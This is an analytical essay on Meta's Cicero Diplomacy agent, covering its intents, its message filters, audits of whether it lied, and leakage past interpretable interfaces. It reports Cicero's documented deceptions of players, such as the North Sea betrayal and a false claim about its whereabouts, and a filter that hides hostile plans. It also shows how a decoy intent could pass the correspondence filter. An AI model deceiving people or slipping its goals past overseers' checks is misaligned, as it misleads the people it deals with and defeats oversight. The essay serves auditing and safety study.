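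Cicero replans after every message, and its conversations change its plans. For the 40 league games, Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. The final orders contained 6.9 supports for other players' units per game, compared with 5.8 in the initial orders. The number of supported moves that Cicero and another player carried out together rose from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, still below the human players' 3.5.

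An intent therefore records Cicero's plan at only one moment, and a friendly message followed by an attack may reflect a plan that changed in between. In the Reddit Q&A, MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, but denied that it intentionally lies to mislead opponents. Goff, who had watched the system's internal state, added that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them" and that it changed its plan later. This is an early example of someone using intents to audit an agent. Goff's account is good evidence about Cicero's own orders for the current turn, if the logs he saw covered the cases in question, but they couldn't show that Cicero "meant" a promise about the following year.

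The way Meta ran Cicero in the league games makes such logs harder to interpret. Players had five minutes to negotiate, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. Meta therefore ran a separate machine for each of the six conversations and another to update the orders. Each conversation machine restarted its work only when the player in that conversation wrote. If Germany offered Cicero a better deal while the machine for France was preparing a message, France could still receive a message based on the old plan. Cicero also reused an intent for several messages in a row when it had received no new messages.

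Cicero could have several intents in use at any moment, and the intent behind its last message to France might differ from the orders it submitted. An auditor who found such a difference would need to know when each plan was made to tell whether Cicero had changed its plan after writing the message or one machine had fallen behind another.

### How much the intents shape the messages

The best evidence that intents affect what Cicero writes comes from expert ratings of messages in 126 positions. Bakhtin and colleagues compared unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model. They also measured each version's perplexity on human messages, which is lower when a model assigns those messages higher probability.

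| What the model receives | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Adding the intents reduced the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to 9. Of the three improvements in the ratings, only this one would pass a standard significance test, if you treat the ratings as independent samples. The gain of ten high-quality messages out of 126 could be luck. The experts also picked the positions because they found them interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary turns.

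In the first row, which serves as a baseline, a model that received neither the board nor the plan still produced messages that experts considered consistent with the plan 76% of the time. Many messages are so general that they fit almost any plan, so a rating of 93% doesn't mean that a reader could work out the plan from 93% of the messages. The improvement in perplexity also needs caution, because the intent model used each human message to produce its label, so the label contains part of the message's content.

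The messages that Bakhtin and colleagues generated for England under different intents also show that the connection between intent and message can be loose. In one plan, England convoys an army to Norway and moves aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. In another, it takes Norway without the move to the Barents Sea and helps France into Belgium. The model wrote the same message to Russia in both cases, asking whether Russia had a problem with an English army in Norway. Under the aggressive plan, it also told Germany about the move to the Barents Sea. The message to Russia was consistent with that plan but left out this move, which Russia most needed to know about.

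Intents clearly make Cicero's messages fit its plan better, but the evidence from games is weaker, and nobody has measured how much intents help Cicero win against humans. In simulated games against six agents that imitate people, Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Against six copies of Cicero, the two versions scored about the same. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that the imitation agents respond only to the number of friendly messages, and that the version without filters could send more. Their results support this, because removing only the nonsense filters raised the score to 35.8%. MetaAI_Official called control through intents critical to the research, but said the team never tested a version without it on people because such an agent would probably frustrate them and reveal itself as an AI.

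### What the filters remove

The largest group of filters is a set of 16 classifiers that screen candidate messages for nonsense. Meta trained them to tell real human messages from damaged ones, which it made by swapping the names of places or powers, cutting messages out of the conversation, or having a weaker model fill in missing words. Cicero discards a message if any classifier scores it above a set threshold. In live games, this removed 53% of the candidates. On a set of 362 messages annotated by experts, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense.

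One of these classifiers screens Cicero's explanations for its orders. Meta had noticed that the dialogue model was bad at explaining complex sets of orders, so it trained this classifier on weak completions of phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because". This classifier alone flagged 19% of candidate messages in live games. It can remove explanations that don't sound human. It receives the board, the conversation and the intents, but not the planner's expected scores, so it can't check whether an explanation matches the planner's reason for choosing the orders. An overseer should therefore not treat Cicero's stated reasons as a record of its planning.

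#### The intent-correspondence filter

This filter removes messages that contradict the plan. It uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. The model estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the candidate message in the conversation. If the message lowers that probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards the message. For instance, if Cicero plans to attack Belgium, a message that promises to stay away should lower the estimated probability of the attack.

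Meta calibrated the filter on the 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which experts had marked as mismatches. The filter caught 13 of those 20 mismatches (65%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%, and the rate may be lower on new messages because Meta used these messages to choose the threshold. The filter also removed 24% of the messages without a mismatch, so about 19 of every 20 messages it removed did not contradict the plan.

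On those figures, about 0.9% of the messages that pass the filter would still contradict the plan, compared with 2% before filtering. If Cicero's 5,277 league messages were similar, roughly 50 would have contradicted the plan at the time, with a range of about 25 to 80 from the uncertainty in the 65% alone. In the live games, the filter removed 18.78% of candidates. An expert who reviewed five self-play games found that most of the removed messages weren't clear contradictions, and called many of them "generic waffle". The expert found no case where the filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero.

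The filter checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. It won't detect a message that misstates what Cicero expects the recipient to do, or one that promises something for next year that doesn't match the intent. It may also miss messages that contradict plans an observer would find very unlikely, which would include some of the best-hidden betrayals. If the threshold is a difference between two probabilities, as the description suggests, the probability of a set of orders that starts at 0.004 can't fall by 0.005, whatever Cicero writes.

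#### The value-based filter

The value-based filter, by contrast, is meant to stop Cicero from revealing plans that the recipient could exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock.

Cicero generates eight candidate messages. For each one, it predicts how reading it would change the recipient's orders, and calculates its own expected score if it plays its planned orders. A filter drops the three messages with the lowest scores, but only when the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1. Cicero then picks one of the other five at random. Meta set the thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

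Suppose Cicero plays England and plans to take Belgium from France. If it writes that it is heading for Belgium, France will probably defend, and England's expected score might be 0.19. If it writes about Munich instead, France may leave Belgium open, and the score might be 0.21. Cicero would discard the message about Belgium if its score is among the three lowest. The correspondence filter would tend to discard a false promise to leave Belgium alone. Messages that neither deny nor reveal the attack are therefore the most likely to pass both filters.

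The value-based filter thus selects words by their effect on the listener. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves describe it as choosing messages that influence the partner's policy to the agent's benefit. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes the combination of intents and value-based filtering as a method for concealing hostile plans. That description fits a case like Belgium, although the filter would equally favour a message that wins France's support for a plan good for both. The filter's influence is modest, since Cicero removes only the worst messages and doesn't search for the most persuasive one. In a test, Diplomacy experts preferred the accepted message over the rejected one in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

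The intent does not show the filter's effect. Cicero would have the same intent for Belgium whether the filter was on or off, and whether it had discarded a warning or a clumsy joke. An overseer could see the effect by logging all eight candidate messages with their estimated scores, which would show what else Cicero could have written and how much each alternative would have lowered its estimated score.

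#### Rules for rudeness, repetition and small talk

The remaining filters are simple rules that block insults, exact repeats and some very short messages. In a sample of 1,330 raw messages from the league games, the rule against short messages removed 10% and the rule against repeats removed 3.8%. Another rule blocks about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", because the dialogue model had learned from people to talk about personal life, other games and problems with the website. That rule removed 0.8% of the sample.

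### What intents cannot express

Intents consist only of orders, so they can't represent an alliance. When Cicero, as France, offered England a truce, the intent could include orders for a French fleet to withdraw and an English fleet to go home, but not the truce itself or how long Cicero would keep it. An overseer would have to infer from one turn's moves whether Cicero was treating England as an ally.

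Intents also leave out arguments. In another test game, Cicero, playing France, wanted Tunis, and Turkey refused to give it up. Turkey changed its mind after Cicero pointed out that it could take Serbia and Rome instead and that Austria would then collapse. The intent could include the Turkish moves that Cicero wanted, but not the argument that persuaded Turkey. An auditor who checked the intents for manipulation would therefore see reasonable moves, but not how Cicero got the other player to agree to them.

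Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents limited Cicero's control over asking questions, explaining its actions and revealing information strategically. Cicero did ask questions, such as whether Germany would block Russia. But an intent can't specify that a message should seek information, and it can't distinguish a real question from one meant to plant an idea.

Meta also used example messages to control Cicero's tone. Before Cicero's first message of a game, Meta inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the conversation history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In one, Austria tells Germany that it always likes to see Germany doing well. The dialogue model then imitated the style of these examples. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages generated with the examples in 73% of cases. An auditor reproducing Cicero's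 opening messages would need the inserted examples as well as the intents.

Finally, Cicero's intents do not determine whether its claims about itself are true. If the dialogue model imitates a person apologising for having been away from the keyboard, the message can't be compared with any order on the board. Only the list of blocked phrases and perhaps one of the nonsense classifiers could block the message, and neither checks the claim against a record of what Cicero was doing.

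### How far an overseer can rely on intents

Intents are legible if the overseer knows where each part comes from. All the orders use the same notation, but Cicero's own orders for the current turn are a plan, the recipient's are mostly a request, and the orders for later turns are a guess about human behaviour. A log that labelled the three kinds separately would prevent much confusion and take almost no effort.

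Cicero's latest intent for the current turn is a faithful guide to its moves, apart from delays between the machines. It is faithful to Cicero's messages in a weaker sense, since most messages don't contradict it but many don't reveal it either. It is also far from a complete explanation of the messages, because the conversation history, the human habits in the dialogue model and the filters all influence the words without changing the intent. An overseer who wants to know why Cicero sent a particular message would also need the rejected candidates and the filter scores.

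An overseer can also set the intents, within the limits of what people usually write about. But the dialogue model's messages can mislead if the intents it receives differ from the planner's orders. Someone could give it a decoy plan for a peaceful turn while the planner submitted an attack. The dialogue model would write friendly messages that fit the decoy, and the correspondence filter would approve them, because it compares each message with the intent and not with the orders that Cicero submits. Meta's code passes the planner's real choice to the dialogue model. To confirm that another agent of this type does the same, an auditor would have to compare its intents with its submitted orders, turn by turn.

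## What outside audits of Cicero found, and whether it lied

The first outsiders to examine Cicero's honesty read its messages, looked at what it did next and called it an expert liar. They did not compare its intents with its orders. Another group ran new games, counted broken promises and found fewer from Cicero than from people. Cicero's developers had already said that its messages match its plans when it sends them, but that the plans sometimes change afterward. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each uses a different test of honesty.

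### What the transcripts show

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that controlling its dialogue through the planner had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They conceded that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. In their survey *AI Deception* (2023, also published in *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues checked this description against transcripts of Cicero's games. They report many examples of deception that Meta's paper left out, and describe four cases.

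The most serious case comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England against any invasion there. Once England had accepted the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin and that England believed it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it allied with England.

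In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say its repeated deception helped it win, though a single game can't show how much.

The other two cases come from accounts published in 2022. In one, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take its guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. The dialogue model wrote this reply without seeing the planner's expected scores, even though the reply sounds like a report of the planner's prediction for Russia. Checking whether the explanation was true would require a log of that prediction.

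In the other, Cicero's infrastructure had gone down for ten minutes, and a player asked where it had been. Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. The statement was false, but comparing it with any set of orders could not have shown that.

Park and colleagues looked for deception and printed selected messages. Their examples establish that Cicero misled people, but not how often.

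Meta's public response did not address the individual cases. According to The Washington Times (2024), the company emphasised that it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy. This is relevant to how far the behaviour might spread to other uses, but not to whether Cicero lied. MetaAI_Official had denied that Cicero lies intentionally in a statement from December 2022, before Park and colleagues published their survey.

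### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides the rates that the transcript cases lack. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human players and 99 Ciceros. The human players knew they would face an AI agent and had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. People and Ciceros exchanged 27,665 messages.

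To compare what players said with the moves they made, the team had to translate English messages into game orders. It used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. If England tells Germany "I will support you there", the full meaning might be that the English fleet in Norway supports the German fleet's move from Skagerrak to Sweden. Annotators labelled 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. About half contained no move, and only 598 fully specified one, because players leave out whatever the map makes obvious. The team trained a parser on these labels and ran it on the new games.

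A player i breaks a commitment when

a ∉ A_final

where a is a move that i has promised in a message, or agreed to at someone else's suggestion, and A_final is the set of orders that i finally submits. The measure doesn't consider what the player was planning when writing. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden, sees a threat from France and moves to Denmark without telling England, that counts. The researchers accept that Germany may have meant no harm, but count the case as deception because England still acted on a false belief.

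The team also logged 2,632 intents from Cicero and 1,328 sets of planned orders from people, all before the negotiations. It used them only to measure persuasion. It counted a player as persuaded if their final orders included a move that another player had suggested and that was missing from their original plan. The team identified broken commitments from only the messages and final orders, so those figures don't show whether Cicero's promises matched its plans when it made them. The logs couldn't have shown this for every message, since Cicero sent nearly eight messages for each logged intent.

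| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Messages the recipient judged to be lies | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | – | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | – | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 7.1% | 21.1% |

By this count, people broke their word to each other twice as often as Cicero broke its word to them, yet they judged twice as large a share of Cicero's messages to be lies as of each other's.

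#### How far the detector's errors matter

The detector made many mistakes. It flagged 39 of 4,792 sampled messages, and experts agreed with 20 of those flags, a precision of 0.51. The experts found 28 such messages in total, so its recall was 0.71. About half of the broken commitments in the table may therefore be false alarms, and the detector missed others.

If the detector's precision and recall were the same for Cicero and for people, the corrected rates would be about 0.55% for Cicero's messages to humans and 1.1% for messages between humans, still a ratio of two to one. If the detector instead wrongly flagged the same share of harmless messages from both, about 0.4%, the corrected rates would be roughly 0.5% and 1.6%, a wider gap.

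But the accuracy test pooled human and Cicero messages, so neither assumption is secure. For example, the parser sometimes outputs a spurious move when a player just answers "Sure". If people write more of these short replies than Cicero does, the detector will produce more false alarms for people. If the detector were half as precise on human messages as on Cicero's, with equal recall, the difference would disappear. The study is decent evidence that Cicero didn't break promises about moves more often than people did, but weaker evidence that it broke them less often.

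The detector also misses much of the deception that Park and colleagues describe. It looks back only one message and misses promises of alliance that name no move. In one game, Italy deceived Turkey by saying it was open to working together against Austria, but the detector found no commitment to check. It also misreads conditional promises. When Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It could similarly misread a promise to defend England "if anyone invaded", and it would miss a lie about having a girlfriend. A low rate of broken commitments is therefore compatible with the deception in the transcripts.

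#### Why people suspected Cicero more

Players thought Cicero had lied to them in 1,005 messages, about 19 times the number of broken commitments that the detector found. They may have noticed deception that the detector can't represent, but they were poor judges of lies. Human senders marked 45 of their messages to other humans as lies. The recipients flagged 162 messages, including five of those 45.

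Players' suspicion of the AI may explain part of the difference. By the end of a game, players could identify which powers Cicero controlled with an F-score of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. Of the 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players did. Players also marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other humans. The team attributes the higher rate of lying to Cicero to players believing that it would not hold a grudge.

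Human players also broke promises that they had marked as true. When Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, France agreed, labelled the answer truthful and then moved into Burgundy. Experts identified 16 lies in a sample of 1,611 human messages, but the senders had marked only three of them as lies. Some senders may have mislabelled their messages, and others probably changed their plans after writing, which is also the developers' defence of Cicero.

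Cicero's messages, honest or not, may also have contributed little to its victories. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. Jonathan May, a member of the team, says in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and that its skill at choosing moves comes from exposure to so much play.

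### Betrayal without a false intent

The developers argue in Cicero's defence that each message matches its intent at that moment, but that its intent can change during a turn and it submits the latest one. Cicero can therefore promise support, make a new plan and attack without basing any message on an intent it did not hold at the time.

Most of Cicero's messages match its intents, but not all. Tests of its filters led to an estimate that about 0.9% of the messages it sent would contradict its plan at the time, which is close to the 0.76% rate of broken commitments to humans. The two figures come from different games and measure different things, so they don't show that mismatches caused the broken commitments. But they do mean we can't assume that every broken promise was sincere when Cicero made it. Promises about later turns are another exception, because the planner never chose the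 orders behind them.

The other steps are true by design, so a betrayal does not require a false intent. In an invented example, Cicero plays France and expects a score of 0.25 if it supports England and 0.24 if it attacks, because England's fleet is guarding the coast. It plans to give support and tells England so. England thanks it and says that the fleet will now sail north. The planner takes this reply into account and expects the coast to be open. Support is now worth 0.26 and an attack 0.29. The difference is enough to outweigh the small penalty that λ puts on unlikely orders, so Cicero attacks.

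Cicero's promise was accurate when Cicero wrote it, but the attack became attractive only because England believed the promise. The planner doesn't have to represent this as deception. It predicts England's orders from what England can know, then looks for the best reply. Bakhtin and colleagues say that when Cicero coordinates an attack with an ally, it has to predict the victim's orders in a way that accounts for the victim not knowing about the arrangement.

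Cicero also has no component that checks whether a new plan breaks an earlier promise and, if so, warns the other player. The value-based filter makes a warning less likely, since a victim who knows about an attack can defend against it. Most people would blame a partner who changed plans and deliberately kept quiet, even if the original promise was sincere. The developers' argument answers the charge that Cicero must have lied when it made the promise, but doesn't address the objection that it let someone go on relying on it.

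The same defence could explain the North Sea case if Cicero changed its plan twice. Park and colleagues are right that the order of the messages rules out the simplest version, in which Cicero sincerely allied with England and only later planned to attack. But Cicero might have planned the attack with Germany, switched to defending England after a message from England, and switched back when it returned to Germany. This is possible because Cicero replanned after every message, and using separate machines for each conversation made it easier. The explanation is still strained, because each switch would have to happen just in time to suit the player Cicero was writing to.

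The reassuring message could also have come from the dialogue model's training. When the model writes to England, its input includes Cicero's conversation with Germany. It learned from people, who often reassure a victim they have just agreed to attack. It could have reproduced that pattern even if the intent did little to prompt it. The message would then be deceptive in effect, but the planner would contain no plan to deceive England. The planner looks only one turn ahead and has no step for building a fake alliance.

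### What counts as lying

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. They deliberately leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or goals, and ask whether its pattern of behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. Under this definition, sincere intent at the time of writing does not rule out deception if Cicero regularly wins trust and then profits from it. But the definition requires a regular pattern, and four cases are weak evidence of one.

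*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, published in 2026, also judges Cicero by its effects. It sorts research on deceptive systems into four levels of risk and places Cicero on the second, "moderate risk", though it accepts that deception was not the design goal. The paper uses a functional definition from Ward and colleagues, under which a system deceives people if it causes them to accept something that the system doesn't treat as true. It finds that Cicero deceived people about its intentions, through the value-based filter, and about its identity, because 82 opponents were not told they were playing an AI.

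The finding about identity is hard to dispute, though Meta's researchers decided not to tell the opponents. The finding about intentions is less clear because it depends on timing. When Cicero promises support that is in its current plan, the promise matches the plan at that moment but may no longer match it a few messages later. A functional definition needs to specify when the auditor compares the statement with the behaviour.

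Michael Bratman's philosophical work on intention helps explain why the developers' account still seems unsatisfactory. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions are relatively stable. Someone who intends to do something has settled the question for the time being, doesn't reopen it without a reason, and makes further plans around it. Other people can then plan around it too.

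Cicero's intents have little of this resistance. The planner runs again after every message, even when nothing in the message calls for a new plan, so an intent is closer to a record of which option currently looks best. When a player writes "I'll support you", the recipient assumes the matter is settled. Cicero may still change its intent after sending that message, so the message can mislead even if it exactly matched the intent when it was sent.

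The same point weakens the charge of premeditation, because a premeditated betrayal requires a plan that lasts from the deal with Germany to the attack on England. Cicero's planner stores no such plan, although the agreement with Germany stays in the conversation and can lead the planner to choose the same orders repeatedly. An auditor could measure how stable the intents are in practice by counting how often a promised order drops out from one plan to the next.

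### Would looking inside settle it?

Some commentators argue that an agent can deceive without having a recognisable component for deception. It can mislead others simply by being wrong about what it will do later, so someone with perfect tools for reading its internals might find no "deception module". They add that training could favour this kind of error, because a promise is more convincing when the agent predicts that it will keep it.

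The first half of this argument fits Cicero well, as the example with England shows, but the second half doesn't fit its training. Meta trained the dialogue model to imitate human messages, and trained the value network in practice games without conversation. Neither process rewarded Cicero for making promises it would later break. If anything favoured such promises, it was probably the developers' choice of settings or the filter that compares messages during play.

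For Cicero's current turn, an auditor with the right logs could recalculate the planner's expected scores and see how close it was to betraying its partner. Others argue that this would settle whether Cicero lied, since a competent planner must have compared betrayal with cooperation. But a planner that compares dozens of possible orders will often consider attacking an ally, even on turns when it keeps its word, so considering a betrayal is not evidence of a lie. The auditor also wouldn't find a betrayal scheduled for next year, because the planner never schedules one.

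To judge whether Cicero lied when it made a promise, an auditor needs to know which orders it was planning when it sent the message. The auditor would need the time of every message sent or received, the intent behind each of Cicero's messages, the planner's latest orders at the time of each message, and the final orders.

| Planned orders when Cicero sent the promise | What happened next | Most plausible reading |
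|---|---|---|
| Included the promised order | A later plan dropped it after news from another player | A change of plan |
| Included the promised order | A later plan dropped it after the recipient relied on the promise | A change of plan that exploited the recipient's trust |
| Contradicted the promise | Cicero submitted the contradictory orders | A statement that was false when Cicero sent it |
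| Contained nothing that corresponds to the promise | Any outcome | The intents can't decide |

When a statement was false from the start, the logs could also help locate the fault. If the message contradicted the intent, the dialogue model had failed to follow the intent and the filter had failed to catch the error. If the message matched the intent but the planner had already changed its plan, the message was based on an outdated plan. Neither case would show that Cicero had chosen to lie, and an auditor would want to check whether such errors occurred more often when they benefited Cicero.

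Neither side of the public argument about the league games has cited a public, timestamped log of the intent behind each disputed message. Park and colleagues worked from transcripts, and Andrew Goff based his assurance that Cicero meant its messages on internal states he watched. Outsiders could run Meta's released code on the transcripts to reconstruct likely plans, but only approximately, because the planner samples at random and the timing of the separate machines affected which plan each message used.

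### Using game values to detect deceptive offers

Without intent logs, an auditor can still ask whether a promise would have been profitable to break. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function to do this for offers that people make. Suppose player j asks player i to play the orders âᵢ and promises to play âⱼ in return. Without the offer, i would play aᵢ, and j might secretly intend to play aⱼ. The method calculates three quantities:

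Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

When player j makes player i an offer, the bait is what i expects to gain by accepting if j is honest. The switch is what i loses if it accepts and j breaks the promise, and the edge is what j gains when i falls for the offer.

In an invented example like the North Sea case, England would expect a score of 0.18 if it relies on French support and receives it, 0.15 if it sticks to its own plan while France keeps its word, and 0.09 if it relies on France but France helps Germany. The bait is the 0.03 England gains by relying on France when France keeps its word, and the switch is the 0.09 it loses if France breaks it. If France would score 0.26 from the attack without England's trust and 0.30 with it, the edge is 0.04. All three are positive, so England should be wary.

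Wongkamjan and colleagues fed these values and a numerical representation of the message text into a small neural network trained on human games in which the senders had labelled their own lies. On 1,000 further messages containing 80 lies, the network flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, a precision of 0.95. It found only 24% of the lies, although the team had set out to catch as many as possible. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the method could convert into orders. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, found 55% of the lies when prompted directly, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies.

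The researchers then applied the method to Meta's much larger collection of games, which has no labels for lies. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and confirmed 73% of them. Like the earlier count of broken commitments, that check can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

An auditor could run the same calculation on Cicero's own promises to find those worth a closer look. But the calculation measures a motive for betrayal, and a player with a motive can still stay loyal. The method wrongly flagged one honest message among the 1,000. It came from Germany, which had offered Russia a deal and kept its word, even though it stood to gain in the short term by betraying Russia.

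## How goals can bypass the component that is supposed to hold them

A complete log of Cicero's intents would still mislead an auditor if something else shaped its messages or moves. *Leakage* is influence on behaviour that passes through or around an interface without appearing in its stated meaning. Much of it is harmless, such as a habit of answering some players quickly. But goals can also leak, and an auditor who reads only the labelled component will then miss them. Researchers have studied leakage mostly in image classifiers, question-answering systems and simple games, so their experiments are better evidence of how it arises than of how common it is in agents like Cicero.

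### A definition and a test

Take an agent in which a planner passes an intent to a dialogue model. Z is the intent as a person would read it. X is the context that both modules can see, such as the board and the conversation. H is the planner's hidden state, meaning all the numbers it computes, and A is the resulting behaviour, here a message. The interface is complete only if

I(A; H | Z, X) = 0

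The left side is a conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much learning the planner's hidden state reduces your uncertainty about the message when you already know the intent and the context. When it is zero, knowing the hidden state doesn't help you predict the message any better than you could from the intent and context alone.

Suppose that, for a given intent and board, half of the messages are warm and half are cold, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the tone. If the planner's hidden state lets you predict the tone correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The hidden state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the tone that bypass the intent.

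A value of zero doesn't prove that the interface works. If the dialogue model ignored the intent and wrote from the board alone, the planner's hidden state would add nothing, and the measure would be zero. The measure also fails when the planner computes everything from context that the dialogue model shares, because H then contains nothing that X lacks, apart from random draws. Cicero comes close to this case, because its planner and dialogue model both work from the board and the conversations.

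An auditor therefore has to intervene as well as measure. The basic experiment is to overwrite the intent Z while keeping the board and the conversation fixed, then generate many messages and compare them with the originals. If the messages stay the same, the dialogue model is working from the context. If they change in a way that the new orders don't explain, the intent has a meaning other than the written one. If they change as expected, the intent is settable, at least in that position. Meta's comparison of three intents for England was a small version of this experiment.

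The reverse experiment changes the planner's internal state while keeping Z and X fixed, and the messages should stay the same. Both experiments can mislead if they create combinations that never occurred in training, because an odd message may then come from unfamiliar input rather than from leakage.

### Extra information in the interface

An interface that passes one choice among eight plans can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the planner instead passes its probabilities for all eight plans, written to three decimals, the interface can carry over 57 bits, because about 2 × 10¹⁷ such lists add up to 1. An overseer who looks only at the most likely plan still reads at most 3 of those bits.

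Capacity is only an upper limit, but experiments show that trained models do use spare capacity. Most of these experiments involve *concept bottleneck models*, in which a concept predictor estimates the probability of named concepts, such as bone spurs, from an input. A label predictor then receives only those probabilities and outputs an answer, such as the severity of arthritis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that these models were about as accurate as end-to-end networks. They also let a doctor read the concepts and correct a wrong one.

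Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined what the concept predictors responded to and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. They suspected that joint training was the cause, because it rewards the concept predictor for passing on anything that helps with the final answer.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that training the two parts one after the other isn't enough to keep extra information out of the concepts. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a concept predictor to report whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer to both was always no, so correct answers could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They then froze the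 concept predictor and trained a second network to classify digits as odd or even from the two probabilities it produced. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities helped because they reflected how much each image resembled a four or a five, and so contained a lot of information about its shape.

Leakage gets worse when the interface lacks a concept that the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, meaning a positive case outranks a negative one in 87.5% of pairs. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its probabilities for the two concepts also encoded information about the third number. Adding a spare,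 unlabelled slot did not prevent this, because the slot did not reliably capture the missing concept.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital example of this. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the number for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also change the encoded signal, and the recommendation could shift for reasons unrelated to the grade. An agent would have the same problem if its vocabulary of plans left out something its behaviour depended on.

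#### Discrete interfaces and separate training

The main defence is to round each concept to yes or no and to train the label predictor on the true concepts, separately from the concept predictor. Parisini and colleagues write that such a model cannot leak, by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the images. Even after rounding, a label predictor trained on predicted concepts can learn to use extra information encoded in them. Training it only on true concepts prevents this, because the concept predictor's outputs are then not part of its training data.

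When the concepts cover the task, this defence can work with little loss of accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that separately trained models did about as well as jointly trained ones. When the concepts omit something the task needs, the model loses whatever the leak supplied, and in the task with three numbers its score falls from 0.999 to 0.875. Havasi and colleagues proposed models with hard, yes-or-no concepts in 2022, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc way to impose the bottleneck that the original design lacked. Concept embedding models, another popular design, instead let more information through by representing each concept as a whole vector. Parisini and colleagues conclude that this extra information is the main reason for their accuracy.

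#### Measuring the leak

Several researchers have tried to measure leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the concept probabilities ĉ add about the answer y once you know the yes-or-no concepts c. This is the condition above with no shared context. Parisini and colleagues instead compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. They report that their scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures.

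Correcting the concepts is a test for leakage that also works for agents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes teams of agents whose policies contain concept bottlenecks. The test overwrites each agent's concept estimates with the true values from the environment. Agents that rely only on the concepts should then play at least as well as before, while agents that hide other information in their estimates should play worse. The auditor needs those true values, which are easy to get in a simulated game but hard to get for an agent's own intentions.

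### Modules that use the shared context directly

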